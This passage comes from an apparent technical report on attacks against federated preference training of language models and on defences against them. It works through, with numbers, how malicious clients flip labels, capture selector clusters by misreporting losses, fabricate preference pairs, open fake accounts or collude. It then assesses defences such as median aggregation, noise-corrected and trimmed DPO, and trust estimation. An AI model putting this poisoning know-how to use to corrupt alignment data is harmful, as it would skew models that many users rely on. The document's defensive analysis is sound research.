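Suppose each honest selector picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three honest selectors then label 90% of pairs correctly by majority vote. If attackers control one of the three and make it always choose the worse answer, only 64% of the labels are correct, because both honest selectors have to be right. Real selectors start from the same base model and probably make many of the same mistakes. If the two honest selectors always agreed, 80% of the labels would be correct.

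Attackers who control two selectors decide every label. They don't need a majority of clients to do so. Under the earlier calculation for pooled data, if 80% of honest judgements favour A, attackers who always favour B reverse the result once they hold more than 37.5% of the data. Take the 200 clients from the question-answering experiment, and assume that they have equal weights and equal amounts of data on the topic. The number of attackers needed depends on how they are distributed:

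| Arrangement | Attackers needed to reverse the labels |
|---|---|
| FedBis, one selector | 76 |
| FedBiscuit, three clusters, attackers fill one before entering another | 93 |
| FedBiscuit, three clusters, attackers split between two | 52 |
| FedBiscuit, five clusters, attackers split between three | 48 |

Attackers who report their losses truthfully may all end up in one FedBiscuit cluster, but by misreporting them they can split evenly between two. This can give them more influence, just as a minority of voters has more power when it narrowly wins most electoral districts than when most of its members live in one.

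Attackers can also switch selectors during training. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues with three selectors, 350 rounds remain after the warm-up. The server groups the clients seven times in the summarization task and four times in question answering, and an attacker can choose a different selector to influence each time. Honest clients can correct a selector after the attacker leaves it, but only gradually, because each client contributes a small part of the update. Attackers can also affect every selector during the warm-up, when the server chooses clients at random.

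Equal cluster sizes make it harder for attackers to capture clusters. Suppose 182 of the 200 clients are honest and prefer the first selector, while five honest clients prefer the second and another five prefer the third. Without size limits, four attackers could join each small cluster and control two of the three votes with eight clients in total. With equal sizes, they would need 52. Wu and colleagues chose equal clusters because a selector trained by very few clients may overfit to their preferences.

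The same limit can hurt honest minorities. If 20 of the 200 clients share an unusual preference, the server fills the rest of their cluster with about 46 others, who may outweigh them. When attackers crowd into a popular cluster, the server also moves honest clients to selectors that suit them less.

Groups with the same number of clients can also have unequal influence if the server weights clients by dataset size. In the summarization data, the busiest person made 14% of all the comparisons. If that person's cluster holds a third of the data, their client would have 42% of the cluster's weight. By the same rough calculation, that would be enough to control the cluster's selector.

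The server can see how each selector votes, and a selector that often disagrees with the other two is worth investigating. It may represent an honest minority, though, and if attackers control two selectors, the honest one will be the outlier. Assigning clients at random to clusters of equal size would prevent attackers from choosing their cluster by misreporting losses. With 60 attackers among 200 clients, each cluster would contain about 20 attackers, fewer than the 26 needed to control it. If those 60 could choose their clusters, they could control two. But random clusters would no longer group people with similar preferences, which is one of FedBiscuit's main purposes.

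## Can aggregation remove the incentive to misreport preferences?

An aggregation rule can remove the incentive to lie for a participant that only wants the model to fit its own preferences. Known rules achieve this only under strict assumptions or by leaving the other participants worse off, and they protect much less against a client that wants to do damage. The proofs below cover RLHF with pooled data, so conclusions about a federation have to be derived from them.

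A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can get a result it likes better by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea from economics to the people who label preference pairs.

### Strategic clients and saboteurs

A strategic client misreports its preferences to get a model that suits them better, while a saboteur wants to make the model worse for everyone else. Formally, a saboteur is a labeler whose true reward is highest for answers that hurt the others. Strategyproofness then implies that it does best by reporting its preference for those answers truthfully, which may still do enough harm for its purposes.

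The property holds whatever other clients report, so honest clients have no reason to start lying when saboteurs are present. Limiting the damage from a saboteur requires a different kind of guarantee, one that holds when an attacker controls some share of the data, regardless of motive.

### How one labeler gains by lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues model k labelers who each judge n fixed pairs of answers. Each answer has d numerical features, such as length or politeness, and labeler i's reward for it is the sum of these features weighted by θ_i. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A labeler misreports by labeling as if its weights were different. The server's goal is to find the policy that maximizes *social welfare*, the average reward across labelers.

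Labelers can manipulate two existing methods by misreporting their preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeler's weights and picks the policy with the highest average reward, using cautious estimates. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that is best for the worst-served labeler.

Suppose that answer A has the features (0.5, 0.5), answer B has (0.75, 0), and there is enough data to estimate the weights exactly. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Truthful labels give A a total reward of 1 and B 0.75, so Pessimistic Social Welfare picks A and labeler 1 gets a reward of 0.5. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and labels according to (1, −1), A's total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the method picks B and labeler 1 gets 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF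 if labeler 2's weights are (0.5, 0.5).

A second example, with eleven labelers and three features, shows how much damage one strategic labeler can do. Ten labelers care only about the first feature, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the third. Answer A scores almost 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Answer B scores 0 on the first, 0.01 on the second and almost 1 on the third.

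With truthful labels, A's total reward is about 1 and B's is 0.01. The eleventh labeler then pretends to care only about the irrelevant third feature, with a weight of 1. B's reported total is now slightly higher than A's, so B wins. The eleventh labeler gains 0.01, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.01. A federated client could easily do this by fabricating pairs that differ only in the third feature.

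Kleine Buening and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large" misalignment. This is true of the ratio between the best and actual welfare. The example works because the other ten labelers care so little. If each of them had a weight of 1, A's total would be about 10, and the lie would fail. With limits on weights and features, the absolute loss in average reward also shrinks as the number of labelers grows.

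### The price of a strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof RLHF method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare, however much data it has.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which states that a voting rule that picks a single winner, where at least three alternatives can win, is strategyproof only if one voter dictates the result. The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem by giving each answer its own feature. Each labeler values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0.

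Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator and ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A. With ten labelers, A's average reward is about 0.1, while B's would have been almost 1.

Using a random rule does not avoid this. Suppose that ten labelers all have different favourites but share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. A rule that picks a labeler at random and chooses that labeler's favourite gives an average reward of about 0.1, because it never picks the shared second choice.

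Some researchers use payments to make lying unprofitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and instead restrict the problem.

### A median of estimated rewards

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, replaces the average with a median. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explain a labeler's choices.) It works as follows:

1. The server estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's own pairs.
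2. It draws a confidence set around each estimate, a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as n grows.
3. It takes one point from each labeler's region and computes the median of each weight separately. It does this for every possible combination of points, which gives a set of possible median weights.
4. It scores each policy by its lowest reward under any weights in that set.
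5. It picks the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee holds only if a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. A labeler that wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median is positive, the policy already maximizes the feature. If the median is negative, the labeler's weight is already above it, and reporting a larger weight does not move the median.

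The lie about the irrelevant feature also fails under the median. Ten of the eleven reported weights on that feature are 0, so the median is 0 and A wins.

Without the independence assumption, lying can pay again. Suppose that answer A offers only the first feature and answer B only the second, each at level 1, and that the server has to choose between them:

| | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Median |
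|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on first feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight on second feature, truthful | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight on second feature, labeler 1 reports 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The truthful medians favour B, although labeler 1 prefers A. Labeler 1 can get A by hiding its interest in the second feature, which lowers that feature's median to 0. Real answers routinely involve such trade-offs, since an answer cannot be both very short and very thorough. The assumption is therefore a serious restriction for language models.

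Even with the assumption, the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. Apart from constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most

κ_i √(d/n)

by lying, where κ_i is larger if the labeler's pairs leave some possible policies poorly covered. Four times as many pairs halve this bound. If everyone is truthful, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

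√(d/k) + k · κ* · √(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the worst labeler's pairs cover the best policy. The same bound holds if labelers use any strategy that is never worse than another, because such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign. The constants matter too. The estimation error includes a factor of about 5 if rewards can reach 1, and about 22 if they can reach 3.

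The first term comes from using the median instead of the average. In their preprint, Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the two converge as labelers are added, for any distribution of weights with thin tails. This is true if the distribution is symmetric but can be false otherwise. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median stays near 0.1 and the average near −0.34, however many people take part. The median rule favors a majority with a mild preference over a minority that cares ten times as much. The preprint contains no experiments that would show how often this happens.

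### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a case where ordinary RLHF with pooled labels is strategyproof. They start from *voting by issues*, where each issue is a prompt with two possible answers and each person votes for one. The rule may turn the votes into a probability in any way, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote decides the issue. Such a rule is strategyproof because a vote on one issue affects only that issue, and voting for the answer they like less cannot help a person.

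Pooled RLHF comes close to such a rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if training and deployment use the same mix of prompts, the trained model serves each person as well on average as a system that answers each query by following a randomly picked labeler's choice. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, their labels are votes, so the result is voting by issues and no labeler gains by lying.

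Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are noisy, and how often a labeler chooses A over B indicates how strongly they prefer it. Someone who mildly prefers A might honestly choose it 60% of the time. If that person is one of ten equally weighted labelers, choosing A every time raises the model's probability of A by 4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler can always gain by exaggerating in this way.

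This is why their result is compatible with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose labelers manipulate these noisy choices. When labels reveal only which answer a person prefers, labelers cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. The gap between noisy RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as choices become more consistent. The bound on a labeler's contribution to the gap includes a factor that falls from 0.37 when the labeler's smallest margin is 1 to 0.05 when it is 3.

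The aggregation rules also differ. Pessimistic Social Welfare is designed to find the policy with the highest reward, while Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the deployed model chooses between answers with the probabilities learned from the labels. In the earlier formula for the best RLHF policy, their assumption corresponds to β = 1 and a reference model with no preference between the answers. Their proof does not cover β = 0.1, where the policy multiplies every learned margin by ten.

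Voting also does not measure how much people care. If nine labelers prefer A by 0.1 each and one prefers B by 5, B gives the higher total reward, but following a random labeler selects A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the relative loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large. They found only limited losses in four datasets on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the losses were smaller where people agreed more. They calculated these outcomes from people's estimated preferences, so the tests do not show how people would behave if lying could benefit them.

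### What a federation would need

The median method fits one part of the federated arrangement well, because the server needs only each client's estimated weights and a measure of their uncertainty, which the client can calculate without uploading any pairs. A client could send false weights, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under the independence assumption, reporting its true weights directly is its best choice. However, the server must see each client's weights, which reveal the client's preferences and which secure aggregation would hide.

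All clients must also use the same fixed features. A reward model with a frozen network and a trainable last layer meets this condition. FedDPO adapters do not, because no single adapter parameter represents a preference. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the coordinate-wise median of their updates.

Each client also needs a lot of data. If the number of clients doubles, each needs four times as many pairs to keep the second term of the bound the same. The worst-covered client determines that term, and in the FedBis summarization data at least one client had only one comparison. A client that chooses its own pairs can also leave some features almost uncovered, which weakens the limit on what it could gain by lying.

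Voting by issues requires the server to fix each client's voting weight in advance. FedAvg instead weights clients by the dataset sizes they report. A client that fabricates preference pairs can also cast as many votes as it likes on one topic. Designs in which the server sends every group the same questions come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. The server could also ask each group to vote for one of two answers instead of returning a score. Groups could then no longer exaggerate their preferences, but the server would not learn how strong those preferences are.

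Both approaches also require one identity per participant. Suppose that seven of ten honest clients want more of some feature and three want less. The median weight is positive, and one more client cannot change its sign. But if someone opens five accounts that all report wanting less, eight of the fifteen clients are on that side and the median becomes negative. In general, the fake accounts have to outnumber the majority's lead, which is four here. Each account could report its owner's true preferences and misrepresent only how many people hold them. With random labelers, five fake accounts out of fifteen would decide a third of the answers.

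Checking identities does not prevent collusion between real participants. Suppose there are three clients and two features that a policy can set independently to 1 or −1. Client 1 has weights (3, −1), client 2 has (−1, 3) and client 3 has (−3, −3). The median of the truthful weights is −1 for each feature, so the policy sets both features to −1. Clients 1 and 2 each get a reward of −2, and client 3 gets 6. If clients 1 and 2 agree to report a positive weight on both features, both medians become positive. Each of them then gets 2, and client 3 gets −6. Neither could have gained by lying alone, so the median rule is strategyproof in this example, but two clients can still gain by misreporting together.

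## Can training be made to withstand flipped labels?

Several training losses tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. In FedDPO, each client computes the loss on its own machine, so a robust loss helps honest clients whose labels contain mistakes, but a malicious client can ignore it, or skip training and edit its adapter. A robust loss constrains attackers only if the server applies it to pairs it holds or can decide how much weight each source gets.

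FedBis comes closest to the first case, because its server can read the pairs it uses to train the language model. But if attackers have reversed the selector on some topic, all the labels on that topic are false, which leaves no correct labels for a robust loss to use. The experiments below used centrally held preferences and had no federated clients.

### Correcting for random flips

Suppose that someone flips each label independently with probability ε. Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss of a pair with the correct label and L(l, w) its loss with the label swapped. The aim is a corrected loss C that equals the clean loss on average over the random flips, whichever answer is really the better one:

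(1 − ε) · C(w, l) + ε · C(l, w) = L(w, l)

(1 − ε) · C(l, w) + ε · C(w, l) = L(l, w).

Solving these two equations gives

C(w, l) = [ (1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the noise-corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as subtracting out the contribution of the flipped labels. Differentiating C shows that the correction adds a constant to the usual DPO weight σ(−h) of a pair with margin h:

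σ(−h) + ε / (1 − 2ε).

If a share p' of the observed labels favours answer A, training now settles where

σ(h) = p' + (2p' − 1) · ε / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced an honest share of 0.80 to 0.68. The corrected loss restores the share to exactly 0.80, since 0.68 + 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.80.

The user has to supply ε, and a wrong value does harm. If no labels have been flipped and 90% of people prefer A, setting ε = 0.2 gives the loss a target share of 1.17. A share cannot exceed 1, so the margin grows until training stops.

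The flip rate must also be below one half, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) assumes in its flip model. At exactly one half, the formula divides by zero. If the rate could be higher than that, we cannot tell from the labels alone which answer people prefer. An observed share of 0.68 could come from an honest share of 0.8 with 20% of labels flipped, or from an honest share of 0.2 with 80% flipped.

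The correction can make targeted flips more harmful. In the rare-topic example, two attackers reduced the observed share for A to 0.32, a margin of −0.77. A loss set to ε = 0.2 treats the false majority as a true one weakened by noise and strengthens it to a margin of −1.43. Setting ε to 1%, the true flip rate over the whole dataset, leaves the margin almost unchanged at −0.79. Correcting the margin would require a separate flip rate for that topic, which the server would know only if it had already found the attack.

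### Losses that distrust surprising labels

Newer methods try to identify wrong labels. Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to exp(−L/β'), where L is the pair's current loss and β' is a setting. With β' = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability the current model assigns to the label, so unlikely labels count for less. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels reduced DPO's preference accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2% and Dr. DPO's from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO's lead grew from 2.6 to 3.6 points, so most of it existed before any labels were flipped.

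After the first 30% of training, *wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds pairs in each batch that the model ranks against their labels, and mixes some of the loss for the opposite label into theirs. Swapping a label lowers a pair's loss by exactly −h, where h is its margin, so pairs with the most negative margins get the most correction. The method then limits extreme losses by winsorizing (the "w" in the name), which pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile down towards that level.

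Liu and colleagues tested randomly flipped labels on PKU-SafeRLHF with the language model Pythia-2.8B. The figures below come from a later version of the paper, which renames the method CompassDPO. One of two automatic judges rated the safety of the answers.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe answers, no flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
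| Noise-corrected DPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| wDPO / CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

The new method scores best in every column, but it was already far ahead with no added flips. Its win rate fell by 4.8 points as flips increased, compared with only 2.4 for plain DPO. The dataset already contains some noise, which may explain part of the lead. Capping the losses also helped more than correcting labels when Liu and colleagues tried each alone. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method trains better on this dataset than that it resists additional flips. The flips were random, and a targeted attack could produce quite different results.

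*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each comparison while it trains the policy. A penalty keeps the reliability at 1 whenever the label matches the model's ranking, so only labels that contradict that ranking can lose influence. The language model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of DPO trained on clean labels. The paper proves that the method can identify flipped comparisons in a linear model, but the proof requires an initial fit that already points in the right direction.

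That requirement is a problem in a federation. All three methods judge a label by the current model, and a client's current model is the shared one, which attackers have helped to train. Suppose attackers have pushed the margin of an honestly labelled pair to −2. Plain DPO would pull it back with a weight of 0.88. Dr. DPO with β' = 1 multiplies that weight by 0.12, apart from a factor common to the whole batch, so the pair affects training no more than one that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 2. If wDPO corrects the label by more than 88%, the honest client trains towards the false preference. These effects follow from the formulas, but the experiments did not cover them. Honest clients that adopt a robust loss to handle their own labelling mistakes may therefore lose some of their ability to repair a poisoned model.

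### Preparing for the worst dataset nearby

Distributionally robust training optimises for the worst dataset within some distance of the real one. Two such methods from 2025 are WDPO, which uses the Wasserstein distance, and KLDPO, which uses the KL divergence. According to *TPO* (2026), both consider shifts in the entire distribution of preference data, whereas noise-corrected DPO deals with wrong labels.

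In practice, KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with high losses, the opposite of what Dr. DPO does. That makes sense if a high loss comes from a group that the data under-represent, but a pair with a deliberately false label can also have a high loss. The fairness rules for group scores have the same problem.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider uncertainty only in the preferences, because they find that accounting for broader uncertainty is too conservative and requires too much computation. Their loss is equivalent to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. This penalty can shrink a margin learned from flipped labels, but there is no reason to expect it to recover the true preference when most of the labels are flipped.

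### A defence against chosen flips

Yang and colleagues designed their robust DPO to withstand an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, and believe it is the first DPO method of this kind. The defender holds N labelled pairs and knows that at most K have flipped labels, but does not know which ones and has no clean data to compare them with.

*Trim-K* relies on the constant gradient shift βv that a flipped label causes in a log-linear policy, where v is the feature difference between the two answers. The length of this shift, s = β‖v‖, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the defender can calculate it from the attacked data before training. The method ranks all pairs by s, deletes the K highest and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. This removes the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, whether or not they were flipped.

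*Soft-Trim-K* keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the pair at rank r, for r up to K, to

exp( −(K + 1 − r) / τ ).

The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the top pair has a weight of 0.09 and a pair halfway to rank K has a weight of 0.30. Every pair below rank K has a weight of 1.

For Trim-K, the gradient on the attacked data differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

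(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K),

where S is the sum of the deleted scores and δ is the highest score that remains. The first term bounds the cost of throwing away data, and the second bounds the effect of any flips that survive. Dividing this total by the curvature of the loss gives the limit on parameter movement mentioned earlier, and the KL divergence between the attacked and clean policies is at most half the square of that limit.

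The bound for Trim-K is always larger than the bound for no defence. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, and the Trim-K formula adds two further terms to S/N. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, K is 50, the top 50 scores are 0.2 and all the others are 0.05. The bound is then 0.0151 with Trim-K and 0.010 without a defence. Trimming helps only when discarding the data does much less harm than the first term of the Trim-K formula allows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not rank the methods, so the case for trimming rests on experiments.

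Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs from SHP, a frozen text encoder with 384 features, and β = 1. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test, in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest s, or with their own targeted attack. The targeted attack steers the policy to the opposite side of the reference model from the clean policy. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy DPO learned on clean data, computed on 100 candidate answers per prompt, so lower is better. "Regularised" means the loss also penalises the squared distance between the policy's parameters and the reference model's.

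| Method | No attack | Random | Highest s | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
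| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Noise-corrected DPO, which was given the true flip rate, was the best method against random flips. But under the targeted attack, it ended up 3.7 times as far from the clean policy as DPO with no defence. Dr. DPO did almost as badly because it gives more weight to pairs that are easy to fit, which can be the attacked ones. So a good result against random flips is poor evidence that a method protects against an attacker.

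Trim-K almost cancelled the attack on the highest-scoring pairs, which are the pairs it deletes. The zeros in the first column assume that the defender knows there is no attack and sets K to 0. With clean data and K still at 48,000, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018, the same as under the attack on the highest-scoring pairs. Under the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than plain DPO. It deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, so 25% of the remaining labels were still false, and it also deleted nearly 28,000 correctly labelled pairs. Regularisation provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, and trimming added a little.

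WDPO had the lowest figure under the targeted attack, but it ended about 0.1 from the clean policy even without an attack. It is steady partly because it never learns the clean policy.

At lower flip rates, these defences can leave the trained policy further from the clean policy than using no defence. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, measuring divergence from the clean policy over two answers per prompt instead of 100. Regularised Trim-K halved the divergence when 20% of SHP labels were flipped, from 0.076 to 0.038, but doubled it when 5% were flipped, from 0.015 to 0.030.

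The defender also has to choose K. The guarantee fails if K is below the true number of flips, but a higher K discards more good data. In another test with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought each trained policy closest to the clean one. For the two unregularised methods, the best choice was not to trim in 16 of 18 runs. A real defender could not choose K this way, because it has no clean policy to compare with.

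Neural networks are harder to handle because the effect of a flipped label changes as the network trains, and no guarantee covers them. In a small network with eight hidden units and 30% of labels flipped, regularised Trim-K reached 0.115, compared with 0.141 for regularisation alone and 0.213 for plain DPO. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the Trim-K result to 0.106.

A FedDPO server cannot use Trim-K because it has neither the pairs nor their features. If clients sent it the features, an attacker could fabricate pairs with small feature differences that all push in the same direction. Trim-K's score measures only the size of a possible shift, so it would keep these pairs, and their many small shifts could add up to a large one.

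### Estimating how far to trust a source

A server that knows who supplied each judgement can look for unreliable sources instead of unreliable pairs. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend the Bradley-Terry model with a trust value α for each expert. Expert k prefers A to B with probability

σ( α_k · (R(A) − R(B)) ),

where R is a reward model shared by all the experts. A positive α means that the expert's labels tend to agree with the shared rewards. If the labels have nothing to do with the rewards, α moves towards zero and they lose their influence. If an expert consistently reports the opposite, α becomes negative and the method inverts the labels. A client that flips everything thus ends up supplying useful data.

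Training learns the rewards and trust values together, and reversing all of them produces exactly the same probabilities, so the labels fit "most experts are honest" and "most experts are lying" equally well. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. They start with all rewards at zero and equal trust so that the larger group sets the direction. With a reliable majority, the method chose the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. On four simulated control tasks, which did not involve language models, it also did better than PEBBLE (the method it extends) and two methods designed to withstand corrupted comparisons.

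In a federation, an honest majority of clients may not be enough, because the loss is a sum over all pairs. A client that fabricates enough pairs could outweigh the honest clients at the start. If the rewards then settle in the wrong direction, the method gives the honest clients negative trust and inverts their labels instead of the attacker's.

An attacker that is honest on most topics is harder to detect. In the earlier example, two attackers each have 1,000 pairs and flip only 50, all on the rare topic. If honest labels match the true rewards 80% of the time, with the same margin on every pair, and honest clients have a trust value of 1, then the attackers' labels match 77% of the time, which gives them a trust value of 0.87. The formula then puts the margin on the rare topic at −0.79, compared with −0.77 without trust estimation. The lower trust value makes the result slightly worse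 because the model infers a slightly larger margin from the labels of a less trusted source. This calculation favours the defence because it measures the attackers' trust against the true rewards. Once the learned reward on the topic has reversed, their false labels agree with it and their trust rises.

The server could estimate trust in each client separately for each topic. But the attackers hold 100 of the 124 pairs on this topic, so a method that counts pairs would treat their labels as correct and invert the honest clients' labels. Counting each client equally would give the eight honest clients the majority, although three pairs per client are very few for estimating trust.

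Inverting labels also penalizes honest disagreement. The method assumes one true reward for everyone, so a community with sincerely opposite preferences looks like an adversarial expert. Robust aggregation might ignore that community, but giving it a negative trust value would train the model towards the answers its members like least.

### Filtering on the client's device

The server could ask each client to clean its own data. *FedDetox* (2026) filters toxic data on the client's device and is designed for clients that hold such data unintentionally. But a malicious client can switch off this kind of filter. The server receives an update either way, so it needs further evidence to know whether the filter ran.

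A toxicity filter would also need some adjustment for preference pairs. The honest pair in the bomb example is useful because its rejected answer contains dangerous instructions, but a filter that removed every pair with toxic text would remove it along with the flipped one. The filter would keep fabricated pairs in which a polite refusal beats a helpful answer about vaccines, since neither answer is toxic.

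Secure hardware could let a client prove to the server that it had run an approved program with the filter and a robust loss built in. This would stop the client from editing its adapter afterwards or inflating its dataset size, if the program controlled both. The client could still feed the program false preferences, and the program would train on them.
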